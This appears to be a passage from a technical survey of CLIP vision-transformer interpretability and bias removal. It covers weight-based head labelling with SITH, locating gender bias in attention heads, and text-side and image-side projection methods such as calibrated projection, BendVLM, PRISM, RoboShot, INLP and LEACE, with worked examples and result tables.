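TextSpan's descriptions depend on the images used to collect the head outputs. If none of those images shows snow, a head for winter scenes will get some other label. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid this by analysing the matrix $W$ of each head, in a method they call SITH. A singular value decomposition writes the action of the matrix on a patch vector $z$ as

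$$Wz = \sum_{j} \sigma_j\,(u_j\cdot z)\,v_j$$

The head projects its input onto $u_j$, scales the result by $\sigma_j$, and outputs it along $v_j$. Each head in ViT-L/14 has 64 such pairs. SITH maps $v_j$ into the shared space, centres it, and describes it with a few entries from ConceptNet, a database of 1.35 million words and phrases. It adds one entry at a time, scoring each candidate by its similarity to the part of $v_j$ not yet explained, plus a bonus for similarity to the entries already chosen.

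SITH's results often agree with TextSpan's. For L22H7, TextSpan's first description is "Serene winter wonderland", and SITH describes the strongest direction with "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Both methods also describe L22H2 as a location head. This agreement is good evidence for the labels because TextSpan uses images and SITH uses weights, although both rely on the same text encoder. SITH is also more specific, since it can separate the red and green directions in a colour head.

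The bonus for similarity may make the explanations look more coherent than the directions are. If a direction combines two unrelated concepts, the algorithm tends to find more words for the first and leave out the second. Reversing the signs of both $u_j$ and $v_j$ leaves the matrix unchanged, but SITH allows only positive weights, so it describes only one end of each direction. The method also still uses some image data, because the centring step uses the mean embedding of CC12M, a collection of 12 million web images.

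Removing single directions is more selective than removing whole heads. Gentile and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how strongly each direction's description concerned backgrounds or locations. They then removed the directions rated 3 or more out of 5 by setting $\sigma_j$ to zero. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%.

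They report that this beats TextSpan, which scored 68.0% in their comparison. But they set TextSpan's location heads to zero instead of to their average, because computing an average requires images. With averages, TextSpan originally scored 72.9%, so SITH is better only when there are no images to average over. Other edits had small effects. Strengthening the directions relevant to a task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three datasets.

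### Locating gender bias in attention heads

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) applied the decomposition to social bias. They classified 25,416 FACET photographs into 42 professions using a ViT-L/14 trained on the web dataset LAION-2B. The model was right 64.3% of the time. It labelled 78% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors.

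The measure of bias was Cramér's V between gender and predicted profession, computed separately for the people in each profession. V is 0 if the predictions have the same distribution for men and women, and 1 if they depend on gender as strongly as possible. Gender differences were statistically significant in 19 professions, with an average V of 0.381. Age differences were significant in only 7.

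To find the responsible heads, the researchers first averaged the embeddings of five phrases, such as "Woman" and "Feminine face", for each profession and each demographic group. They compared these averages with each head's average output for a profession, and flagged heads whose output was clearly closer to one group and had some relation to the profession. As a separate check, they added the group and profession embeddings to TextSpan's pool to see whether a gender term appeared among a head's top descriptions.

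The head's average output for all doctors shows whether it leans towards one gender, but not how its output differs between male and female doctors, which is the difference that causes the unequal errors. Scoring that difference along a man-woman direction would be a more direct test.

The search flagged four heads: L23H4, L21H2, L21H10 and L22H14. Mean-ablating all four lowered the average V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy to 64.7%. For comparison, Yasser and colleagues ablated four random heads from the same layers and repeated this ten times. The average V stayed at 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and accuracy was 64.2%.

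Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds for flagging heads and kept the one with the lowest V on the same images they used to report the result. They acknowledge the risk of circularity and point to the random control, but the control involved no such search. Since the reduction in V is over nine times the standard deviation of the control, selection probably doesn't explain all of it. A test on new images would show whether it does.

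One head, L23H4, was responsible for most of the effect on doctors:

| Heads removed | Cramér's V | Female doctors labelled "doctor" | Female doctors labelled "nurse" | Male doctors labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 13.4% | 78.2% | 39.4% |
| L23H4 | 0.237 | 26.3% | 60.9% | 37.8% |
| L21H2 | 0.355 | 14.0% | 74.3% | 39.4% |
| L21H10 | 0.356 | 16.2% | 73.7% | 38.9% |
| L22H14 | 0.402 | 13.4% | 78.8% | 39.4% |
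| All four | 0.212 | 29.6% | 55.3% | 36.7% |

L23H4 also accounted for 90% of the reduction among craftspeople, where the model often labelled women as sellers. The supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* independently describes this head as one for people, with directions for women, men, boys and couples. The case for L22H14 is much weaker. Removing it slightly increased the bias for doctors, and TextSpan's first description of it was "A silver color".

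The same method worked poorly for age. It flagged three heads, again including L23H4, but removing them lowered the average V only from 0.224 to 0.222. The largest age difference was among guards, where the model recognised 89% of the young and 45% of the older ones. Ablation left recognition of older guards unchanged and raised V for guards from 0.238 to 0.247, though the older group contained only 29 people, so small changes in its results mean little. Yasser and colleagues suggest that age is spread over more heads than gender, but note that their search may be worse at finding age heads.

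They stress that ablation is a way to diagnose bias, not a debiasing method. Even with all four heads removed, the model labelled female doctors as nurses far more often than it did male doctors. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points for doctors but fell by 5.4 for nurses, because the removed signal had pushed pictures of women towards "nurse" whether or not they were nurses. Of the 19 professions with significant gender bias, 11 became more accurate and 7 became less accurate. Removing a head that favours one group can tip predictions towards another. The tests compare only men and women, because the dataset has just 55 images of non-binary people.

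### Where the descriptions are weak

Many heads have no single role. TextSpan's top five descriptions for L22H4 include dogs, toddlers, a waterfront and sports. Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the head may have no coherent role, the pool of descriptions may lack the right words, or the head's role may be clear only in combination with other heads. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) introduces a score for how well a head's descriptions fit one label, which helps identify the heads with reliable labels. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) measured how entangled the heads' labels are in six models. The two large models scored 0.34 and 0.36, and the four smaller ones scored between 0.44 and 0.54, so there is more reason to be cautious about labels from a small encoder.

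A head with several roles is also a problem for editing, because ablating it removes all of them. If a location head also carries some information about a bird's shape, ablating the head removes that information from the classifier too.

The pool of texts limits what any of these methods can find. Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more sentences about patterns they had already noticed, such as colours and letters, which makes heads for those properties easier to recognise than heads for properties nobody thought of. Gentile and colleagues found that ConceptNet reproduced the heads' directions better than three smaller pools, including SpLiCE's. They also point out that pools filtered for unsafe content can't reveal directions for nudity or violence, even though CLIP has them.

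The sum includes only direct contributions to the embedding. An early layer may detect a face and pass the result to later heads but have almost no direct effect on the embedding, so a search among the last four layers would miss its role. The second-order analysis recovers one such indirect path but leaves out how neurons change the attention weights and affect one another.

Parts of the network can also compensate for each other. When Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated only the second-order effects of the neurons in one layer of ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%, but it fell only to 52.3% when they ablated the neurons themselves and let the later layers respond. Mean-ablating a head's direct contribution likewise doesn't remove information about the attribute that other heads add to the embedding, so a newly trained probe may still detect the attribute.

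## Removing an attribute from the text side of a zero-shot classifier

A zero-shot classifier's weights are text embeddings, so editing those few vectors can remove an attribute's influence on its predictions without changing any image embeddings. Chuang and colleagues did this for CLIP in 2023 with a projection previously used to reduce gender bias in word embeddings. Later methods keep the projection but get the directions from a different source or change how much of them to remove.

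### Plain and calibrated projection

Take some prompts that describe the attribute, such as "This is a land background" and "This is a picture of a forest", and put their embeddings in the columns of a matrix $A$. Plain projection replaces the embedding $w$ of each class prompt with $P_0w$, where

$$P_0 = I - A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

Projecting out whole prompts also removes content that the prompts share with the class names, and if the list of backgrounds is incomplete, part of the attribute remains.

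To correct the matrix, Chuang and colleagues add a set $S$ of prompt pairs that name the same class with different values of the attribute, such as a landbird with a land background and a landbird with a water background. After the edit, the two prompts in a pair should have nearly the same embedding. With $z_i$ and $z_j$ for the embeddings of a pair, the calibration loss is

$$\min_P\ \lVert P - P_0\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert Pz_i - Pz_j\rVert^2$$

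The first term keeps $P$ close to the plain projection, and the second penalizes any distance that remains within the pairs. Let the columns of $Z$ be the differences $z_i - z_j$, and let $\lambda' = \lambda/|S|$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $P(I + \lambda' ZZ^{\top}) = P_0$, so the minimiser is

$$P^* = P_0\,(I + \lambda' ZZ^{\top})^{-1}$$

No training is involved beyond inverting one matrix. An embedding passes through the inverse (the calibration) first and through $P_0$ afterwards.

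With a single pair, calibration divides the component along the difference $d$ by $1 + \lambda'\lVert d\rVert^2$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $d$ unchanged. In the earlier example with three coordinates, "male doctor" minus "female doctor" was $(0, 1.2, 0)$, with squared length 1.44. If $\lambda' = 10$, calibration divides the component along $d$ by 15.4 before $P_0$ is applied. The query "doctor" changes from $(0.96, 0.28, 0)$ to about $(0.96, 0.02, 0)$. Its cosine with "male doctor" falls from 0.94 to 0.81, and its cosine with "female doctor" rises from 0.60 to 0.79.

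Chuang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1000 for classification. They use two pairs for CelebA, so $\lambda'$ is 500, and even a difference with a squared length of 0.1 shrinks to at most 1/51 of its size. At this strength, calibration is practically a second projection that removes the differences between class-specific prompts.

### The first results

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

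| Model and dataset | Unmodified | Plain projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 39.6% (77.3%) | 48.1% (83.6%) | 74.0% (78.7%) |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.9% (82.3%) | 61.4% (86.4%) | 82.2% (84.4%) |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3% (84.4%) | uncertain | 68.8% (84.5%) |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8% (87.6%) | 71.1% (87.0%) | 76.1% (86.2%) |

One entry is uncertain because Chuang and colleagues print the same plain-projection figures for ResNet-50 on CelebA and ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds. A separate comparison in their paper repeats the ResNet-50 figures, so the error is probably in the ViT-L/14 entry. *PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) gives 45.3% for that entry, which would mean that plain projection did not help the worst group.

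Plain projection was unreliable. For hair colour with ResNet-50, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points while raising average accuracy by 4.1. A shifted threshold between the classes could explain both changes. Editing the prompt embeddings changes how strongly each class responds to features common to all photographs, which moves the threshold. If the classifier then labelled more people as dark-haired, average accuracy would rise, because most people in CelebA are not blond, and accuracy on blond people would fall. This could happen without changing how much the classifier relies on gender.

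Calibration raised worst-group accuracy in all four cases, by a large margin for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds but by only 3.3 points for ViT-L/14 on CelebA. The choice of $\lambda$ mattered little. Raising it from 200 to 1000 for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds increased worst-group accuracy from 71.8% to 74.0% and lowered average accuracy from 80.8% to 78.7%.

These figures compare well with some methods that use labelled images. An ordinary linear classifier trained on ResNet-50 embeddings of Waterbirds had 93.5% accuracy on average but only 7.9% on its worst group, because it learned to rely on the background. The best method with labels, a small network called a contrastive adapter, reached 83.7% on the worst group with ResNet-50 and 86.9% with ViT-L/14. Text-side editing therefore recovered much of the lost worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 but remained 18 points below the adapter for ViT-L/14.

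Chuang and colleagues also tested image search on FairFace, using ten queries such as "a photo of a smart person". They measured bias with MaxSkew, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the most over-represented group's share of the top thousand images and its fair share. With ViT-B/32, calibration reduced MaxSkew for gender from 0.206 to 0.102. If the fair share is one half, the more common gender's share fell from about 61% to 55%. With ViT-L/14, calibration hardly changed MaxSkew for gender (0.206 to 0.200) but reduced it for race from 0.768 to 0.461.

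### Why editing prompts can replace editing images

A matrix can move from one side of a dot product to the other if one transposes it:

$$(Mw)\cdot x = w\cdot(M^{\top}x)$$

For an orthogonal projection, which is symmetric, this is the equality noted earlier, $(Pw)\cdot x = w\cdot(Px)$: editing the prompts gives the same raw scores as editing the images. Since $P^2 = P$, projecting both sides gives these same scores again:

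$$(Pw)\cdot(Px) = w\cdot(P^2x) = w\cdot(Px)$$

A text-side edit leaves the stored image embeddings unchanged, so they still contain all the information they had about the attribute. This is convenient for a company that has indexed a billion photographs and uses the embeddings for other purposes. However, a new classifier trained on those embeddings can still learn the attribute, and comparisons between images don't change.

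The equivalence holds only before rescaling. Rescaling the edited prompts can change which class wins, as it can with shifts that close the modality gap. Suppose the projected prompts of two classes score 0.20 and 0.19 on an image, so the first class wins. If the prompts have lengths 0.9 and 0.8, rescaling them to unit length changes the scores to 0.22 and 0.24, and the second class wins. Rescaling favours the class whose prompt lost more length in the projection.

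Rescaling the image embeddings doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so projecting the prompt embeddings without rescaling them reproduces the predictions of image-side removal. In image search, rescaling the image embeddings does change the ranking, so one would also need the length of each projected image embedding.

The calibrated matrix $P^*$ is generally not symmetric, because it is a product of two symmetric matrices, and such a product is symmetric only if their order doesn't matter. Its transpose is

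$$(P^*)^{\top} = (I + \lambda' ZZ^{\top})^{-1}P_0$$

so applying $P^*$ to the prompts is equivalent to editing the images in the opposite order, with the projection first and the calibration second.

The order can make a large difference. Let $A$ contain the single vector $(1, 0)$, let the one pair difference be $d = 1.2\,(0.6, 0.8)$, and let $\lambda' = 10$ as before. Take a class weight $w = (0, 1)$, and see how much its score changes when an image moves one unit in the direction of $d$:

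| Edit applied to the class weight | Edited weight | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| $P_0$ only | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| Calibration, then $P_0$ | (0, 0.40) | 0.32 |
| $P_0$, then calibration | (−0.45, 0.40) | 0.05 |

Calibration makes the weight nearly perpendicular to $d$, but the projection then removes a coordinate that helped keep it perpendicular. The published order brings the two prompts of each pair close together, as the loss requires, but it doesn't guarantee that the edited class prompt gives the same score to images that differ along $d$. If images differ along the same directions as the prompts, projecting first is worth trying. The two orders give the same result when each pair difference lies in the span of $A$ or is orthogonal to it.

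### Directions for each query, balanced with photographs

Even a text vector that is equally similar to "male nurse" and "female nurse" may be closer to photographs of female nurses, since images and texts vary in partly different ways. BendVLM, the method of Gerych and colleagues, therefore adds a step that uses photographs. It first projects out directions that a language model's prompts supply for the particular query, as described earlier. It then balances the result $z'$ on a reference collection of images with labels for the attribute but not for the classes:

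1. From each group, select the 100 reference images closest to $z'$.
2. Average their embeddings to get $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$.
3. Find the unit vector closest to $z'$ that is equally similar to $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$.

For two groups, Gerych and colleagues give a formula for the last step, which simplifies to

$$z^* \propto z' - \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)\cdot z'}{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

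The second step is also a projection, but its direction comes from a difference between images instead of from prompts. The method is nonlinear only because this direction changes with the query. For any one query, both steps are ordinary projections. The second step can bring back some of what the first removed, unless its direction is perpendicular to the text directions.

The test searches used negative words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist", and each retrieved 500 faces. The table shows MaxSkew for gender, measured against each gender's share of the collection.

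| Images and model | CLIP | Plain projection | Calibrated projection | BendVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, ViT-B/16 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| FairFace, ViT-L/14 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| UTKFace, ViT-B/16 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| UTKFace, ViT-L/14 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

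The text-only projections increased bias in several cases. On FairFace with ViT-B/16, one gender appeared at 1.4 times its normal rate with plain CLIP and 1.8 times with calibrated projection. This increase is the clearest sign that equalizing similarities between prompts does not necessarily equalize them for photographs. BendVLM lowered the rate to 1.1 times normal. It also had the lowest skew for race, but considerable skew remained, with MaxSkew falling from 0.77 to 0.46 on FairFace with ViT-L/14.

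BendVLM had an advantage over the other methods because its reference photographs were of the same kind as those being searched. Gerych and colleagues split each dataset in half and used one half as the reference collection for the other. A reference collection of studio portraits might work less well for street photographs. The method also needs attribute labels, although they suggest that CLIP could supply noisy ones. For each new query, it calls a language model with 7 billion parameters.

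Balancing did not worsen hair-colour classification on CelebA. For the group where the model did worst, BendVLM separated the hair colours better than plain CLIP and about as well as the earlier projections. Queries that mention the attribute, such as "a picture of a male nurse", should bypass the method, since removing gender would defeat their purpose.

### Letting a language model name the biases

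All these methods require someone to name the attribute first. In PRISM, Molahasani and colleagues give a language model only the class names and ask it which misleading associations CLIP might have with them. The language model then writes descriptions that combine each class with each of these attributes, such as a camel in a desert and a camel in a bamboo forest.

PRISM learns a matrix $P$ from the descriptions by gradient descent. Let $s$ be the cosine between two edited descriptions. The loss is the sum of two averages:

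$$\underbrace{\text{mean}\,(1 - s)}_{\text{same class, different attribute}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{mean}\,\max(0,\ s - m)}_{\text{different class, same attribute}}$$

The first average pulls together descriptions of the same class in different settings, much as calibration does. Alone, it would allow a useless solution in which the matrix sends every description to the same direction. The second average prevents this by penalizing pairs of descriptions from different classes whose cosine exceeds a margin $m$. Although $P$ is called a projection, the loss does not require $P^2 = P$.

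PRISM-mini is a simpler version without the learning. It embeds the attributes named by the language model and projects them out with the formula for $P_0$. Both versions apply the matrix to images as well as text, but editing the text alone would give the same raw scores, because $(Pw)\cdot(Px) = (P^{\top}Pw)\cdot x$. For PRISM-mini, $P^{\top}P = P$, so before rescaling the method differs from plain projection only in the list of attributes.

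| ViT-L/14, worst group (average) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, as measured for PRISM | 36.4% (89.3%) | 72.8% (87.6%) |
| Plain projection | 45.3% (86.4%) | 71.1% (87.0%) |
| Calibrated projection | 68.8% (84.5%) | 76.1% (86.2%) |
| PRISM-mini | 69.5% (92.6%) | 82.6% (84.4%) |
| PRISM | 84.2% (93.6%) | 84.0% (86.9%) |

If the comparison is fair, the choice of attribute prompts alone adds 24 points on Waterbirds and 11 on CelebA, but the baselines don't match. Chuang and colleagues measured unmodified CLIP at 45.3% and 84.4% on Waterbirds, whereas the PRISM paper reports 36.4% and 89.3% for the same architecture, so the prompts or the test images probably differed. The PRISM paper reuses the figures for calibrated projection that Chuang and colleagues published. Calibration gained 23.5 points on the Waterbirds worst group over its own baseline, not the 32.4 reported in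 the PRISM paper.

PRISM also depends heavily on the language model. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 84.0% with GPT-4o, 81.6% with GPT-4o mini and 77.9% with o1, but 68.3% with a small DeepSeek model and 58.9% with a Llama model, both below the 72.8% of unmodified CLIP. The prototypes of Lian and colleagues hardly depended on the language model, probably because a language model can rephrase "male doctor" more easily than it can guess what misleads a classifier.

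PRISM trains on text alone, so Molahasani and colleagues describe it as needing no data. However, they used a learning rate ten times higher for Waterbirds than for CelebA, and a margin of 0.6, the value that gave the best worst-group accuracy on both datasets. Someone without labelled images would have to guess such settings.

To check whether text can reveal the biases of images, they classified written descriptions of birds in different places the same way as photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 33.1% for descriptions and 38.3% for images, which they take as support. But the worst group for descriptions was not the worst group for images, so the results agree less than these numbers suggest. In the group where descriptions had the lowest accuracy, images had an accuracy of 87.6%. Text can therefore show that a classifier relies on the background without showing which images it will get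 wrong.

### Removing only part of the attribute

Lian and colleagues (March 2026) treat the amount of removal as a choice. They split an embedding $e$ into a part $e_{\parallel}$ inside the attribute subspace, which they build from differences between group prototypes, and a part $e_{\perp}$ perpendicular to it. Writing $a = \lVert e_{\parallel}\rVert$ and $b = \lVert e_{\perp}\rVert$, they consider the unit vectors

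$$u(\alpha) = \alpha\,\frac{e_{\parallel}}{a} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\frac{e_{\perp}}{b}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le a$$

The leakage $\alpha$ is the attribute component that remains after the edit. At $\alpha = a$ the embedding is unchanged, and at $\alpha = 0$ the attribute component is gone, as in full projection with rescaling. The utility loss, $V(\alpha) = 1 - u(\alpha)\cdot e$, grows as the edited embedding $u(\alpha)$ moves away from the original embedding $e$.

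They divide each quantity by its largest value and choose the point where the two are equal:

$$\frac{\alpha^*}{a} = \frac{V(\alpha^*)}{1-b}$$

This equation has the closed-form solution

$$\alpha^* = \frac{E - b\sqrt{E^2-a^2}}{E^2+b^2}, \qquad E = a + \frac{1-b}{a}$$

For "doctor" in the running example, $a = 0.28$ and $b = 0.96$, so $\alpha^* = 0.108$. The edit keeps 39% of the gender component and has a utility loss of 0.015, compared with 0.04 for full projection.

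The formula retains nearly the same share of the attribute component for every embedding. When $a$ is small, the condition reduces to $r = (1-r)^2$ for the retained share $r = \alpha^*/a$, so $r = (3-\sqrt5)/2$, or 38%. For $a = 0.6$, the share is 40%. In practice, the formula therefore amounts to removing about three fifths of the component.

Lian and colleagues describe the solution as Pareto-optimal, meaning that reducing leakage further would lose more utility. By their proof, this is true of every $\alpha$ between 0 and $a$, including no removal and full removal. They get $\alpha^*$ specifically because they put leakage and utility loss on the same scale before balancing them. Without that rescaling, balancing the two in the example would leave only 11% of the gender component. The choice is a reasonable compromise for someone with no data, but the mathematics doesn't determine how much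 bias a particular application should tolerate.

The method also comes with a bound on how far an image-text score can move. If $e_I$ and $e_T$ are the original image and text embeddings and $u_I$ and $u_T$ the edited ones, then

$$|u_I\cdot u_T - e_I\cdot e_T| \le \lVert u_I - e_I\rVert + \lVert u_T - e_T\rVert = \sqrt{2V_I} + \sqrt{2V_T}$$

where $V_I$ and $V_T$ are the utility losses of the two embeddings. The bound is correct but loose. Even if the attribute accounts for only 1% of each embedding's squared length, it allows the score to change by 0.12, far more than it takes to reverse a close decision. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is geometric and does not directly protect accuracy or search quality, so the evidence for preserved utility has to come from experiments.

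They tested ViT-L/14 on three tasks. On CelebA, the model classified hair as blond or not, with groups defined by both gender and age. On FACET, it classified people into 18 occupations. On Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, it searched for images using captions with gendered words replaced by "person". The largest gap is the greatest difference between groups, across all classes, in how often the model recognises a class (on CelebA, an average over pairs of groups). Recall is how often the right image was among the first five results.

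| | CelebA, F1 | CelebA, largest gap | FACET, F1 | FACET, largest gap | Flickr30K, recall | Flickr30K, MaxSkew × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.0 | 45.0 | 70.8 | 49.8 | 91.0 | 20.3 |
| Plain projection | 49.3 | 42.1 | 68.6 | 50.2 | 84.4 | 14.1 |
| Calibrated projection | 50.1 | 42.4 | 69.3 | 50.4 | 85.3 | 14.3 |
| PRISM | 52.9 | 40.6 | 69.0 | 48.3 | – | – |
| Lian and colleagues | 56.5 | 40.1 | 70.7 | 47.5 | 90.4 | 11.8 |

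The strongest result is in search, where skew fell by more than 40% and recall fell by less than a point. The result was weaker on COCO with groups defined by gender and skin tone, where skew fell from 13.4 to 10.1 and recall from 83.8 to 81.1. In classification, the method preserved accuracy but left most of the bias in place. For the FACET occupation with the largest gap, the model still recognised one gender 47.5 points more often than the other. F1 improved on CelebA, but not with ResNet-50, where it fell from 60.7 to 58.5 while the largest gap shrank from 30.0 to 21.8.

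Lian and colleagues compare their method with earlier projections, but it differs from them in several ways. It removes prompt differences instead of whole prompts, removes only part of them, and edits images as well as text. They ablate the prompts, the language model and the choice of modality, but not the amount of removal, so it is unclear how much the closed form contributes.

The ablation shows a benefit from editing both modalities. On Flickr30K, MaxSkew × 100 was 13.3 with only the text edited, 13.4 with only the images edited and 11.8 with both edited. With full projection, the second edit would not change the raw scores. With partial removal, it reduces the attribute's contribution to a score further, because that contribution is the product of the text and image components. Keeping about 38% of the component on one side leaves about 38% of the contribution, while keeping 38% on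 both sides leaves about 15%.

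## Removing an attribute from the image embeddings

Editing the prompts corrects one classifier but doesn't change the stored image embeddings. Anyone who wants to remove an attribute before training new classifiers on those embeddings, clustering them or searching with an example image has to edit the embeddings themselves. They can derive the attribute's directions from text or estimate them from images labeled for that attribute.

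### RoboShot: text directions without labelled images

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, apply text directions to image embeddings. Their method, RoboShot, needs only the class names and a language model:

1. Ask the language model for misleading differences between the classes and for real ones. For Waterbirds it may answer "water background" and "land background" to the first question, and "short beak" and "long beak" to the second.
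2. Embed the two answers in each pair, subtract one from the other, and scale the result to length one.
3. Turn the misleading directions into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of $V$, and the real ones into another such set, the columns of $U$.
4. Subtract from each image embedding its component along every column of $V$, rescaling to length one each time.
5. Add the component along every column of $U$ a second time, which doubles it.

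In one example, the first coordinate represents water and the second represents being a landbird. An image of a landbird over water has the embedding $(0.7, 0.3)$, and the class prompts are $(0.4, -0.6)$ for waterbirds and $(-0.4, 0.6)$ for landbirds. The image scores 0.1 as a waterbird and −0.1 as a landbird, so the classifier mislabels it as a waterbird. Projecting out the imperfect water direction $(0.9, 0.1)$ leaves $(-0.02, 0.22)$, which scores 0.14 as a landbird. Then boosting the result along $(0.1, 0.9)$ raises the landbird score to 0.26.

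If a text direction only partly matches the attribute's direction in the image embeddings, removing it leaves some of the attribute in them. Adila and colleagues accept this because they aim to make the misleading components smaller than the useful ones, not to eliminate them.

For zero-shot classification, one could make the same edit to the prompts instead, boosting first and then projecting. RoboShot therefore adds two things to earlier projection methods, the boosting and the automatic choice of directions. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, removal alone raised worst-group accuracy from 27.3% to 35.8%, and removal with boosting raised it to 45.2%, though average accuracy fell by nine points.

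A variant replaces the fixed formulas with a learned matrix, trained to shrink the misleading components and enlarge the useful ones. The loss is linear in the matrix, so it has no minimum and training could keep lowering it indefinitely. Adila and colleagues choose when to stop using as few as 100 labelled validation images.

### Projecting out the difference of means

If each image has a binary attribute label, one can measure the attribute's direction directly from the image embeddings. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the mean embeddings of the images labeled 1 and 0, and let $\delta = \mu_1-\mu_0$. Projecting out $\delta$ gives the two groups the same mean.

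The difference $\delta$ between the group means also includes whatever else varies with the label. Suppose that 60% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, being a woman adds a vector $g$, and being a nurse adds a vector $c$. Then $\delta = g + 0.4c$. If $g$ and $c$ are perpendicular and equally long, projecting out $\delta$ removes 14% of the squared length of $c$. Averaging the gender differences within each profession would give $g$ alone, but projecting out $g$ would leave the group means $0.4c$ apart, so a probe could still predict gender from profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) analyses SPLINCE, a method that makes the group means equal while preserving the covariance between the embeddings and the task label. SPLINCE requires labels for both the attribute and the task.

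### What equal means guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that equal means are exactly what it takes to stop linear prediction. Let $z$ be an attribute with $k$ values, and let a linear predictor output $Wx+b$. Then

$$\inf_{W,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,[L(Wx+b,\,z)] = \inf_{b}\ \mathbb{E}\,[L(b,\,z)]\ \text{ for every convex loss } L \iff \mathbb{E}[x\mid z=1]=\dots=\mathbb{E}[x\mid z=k]$$

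All groups have the same mean embedding if and only if no linear predictor achieves a lower convex loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include those used in logistic regression, least squares and support vector machines.

One direction of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least as high as the loss at the group's average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction for the group's mean embedding. If the group means are equal, every group has the same average prediction, and always guessing that prediction does at least as well as the linear predictor.

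For the other direction, take logistic regression with two groups, where a share $q$ of the images belongs to group 1. The best constant guess is $q$. Starting from there, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}[(q-z)\,x] = -q(1-q)\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

Unless the means coincide, a small weight along $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss.

Equal means also give every linear score, including the dot product with any prompt, the same average in all groups. A threshold on the score can still predict the group. Suppose that all of group A scores 0 on some direction, while a quarter of group B scores −3 and the rest scores 1. Both groups average 0, but the rule "above 0.5 means B" is right 87.5% of the time if the groups are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUROC, which depends on the ranking of scores, not their averages.

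Projecting out the single direction $\delta$ is therefore enough for two groups. For $k$ groups, $k-1$ directions are enough, as for differences between group prompts. So the seven race categories of FairFace need at most six directions, and its nine age groups need at most eight.

### Why a classifier's weights are the wrong direction

Before this theorem, the standard method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed for text embeddings. It also needs attribute labels:

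1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the embeddings.
2. Project out the classifier's weight vector, or all its weight vectors if there are more than two groups.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat until it does no better than guessing the most common group.

A classifier's weight vector usually differs from $\delta$, the difference between the two group means, because a good classifier gives less weight to noisy directions. If both groups are normally distributed with covariance $S$, the best weights are $w = S^{-1}\delta$. Projecting out $w$ leaves a difference of $\delta - \frac{w\cdot\delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}w$ between the means, which is zero only if $w$ and $\delta$ are parallel.

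Take two equally common groups in two dimensions, with overall mean zero and $\delta=(2,1)$. Within each group, let the variance be 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Then $w$ is proportional to $(1,2)$.

| Edit | Mean squared change | Difference of means left |
|---|---|---|
| Project out $w$ (first INLP step) | 2.40 | (1.2, −0.6) |
| Second INLP step as well | 6.25 | 0 |
| Project out $\delta$ | 4.65 | 0 |
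| LEACE | 3.75 | 0 |

After one INLP step, a new classifier can still identify the group 64% of the time, compared with 76% at the start. The second step equalises the means only by deleting the last remaining dimension. Projecting out $\delta$ equalises them in one step and leaves one dimension.

INLP can remove many more dimensions than necessary from real embeddings. Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 parts of speech from a language model's embeddings. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than guessing, while LEACE needed to remove only 17. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared one mean-difference projection with 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings. The single projection blocked linear prediction about as well and changed fewer of the words' nearest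 neighbours, but INLP scored better on a test of stereotyped associations.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from their experiments that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace. Given the theorem, that number may instead reflect which directions they chose. Similarly, in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, removing one INLP direction barely lowered a probe's accuracy for gender. This doesn't show that gender needs several directions, since removing $\delta$ alone would have blocked the probe on the data used for fitting.

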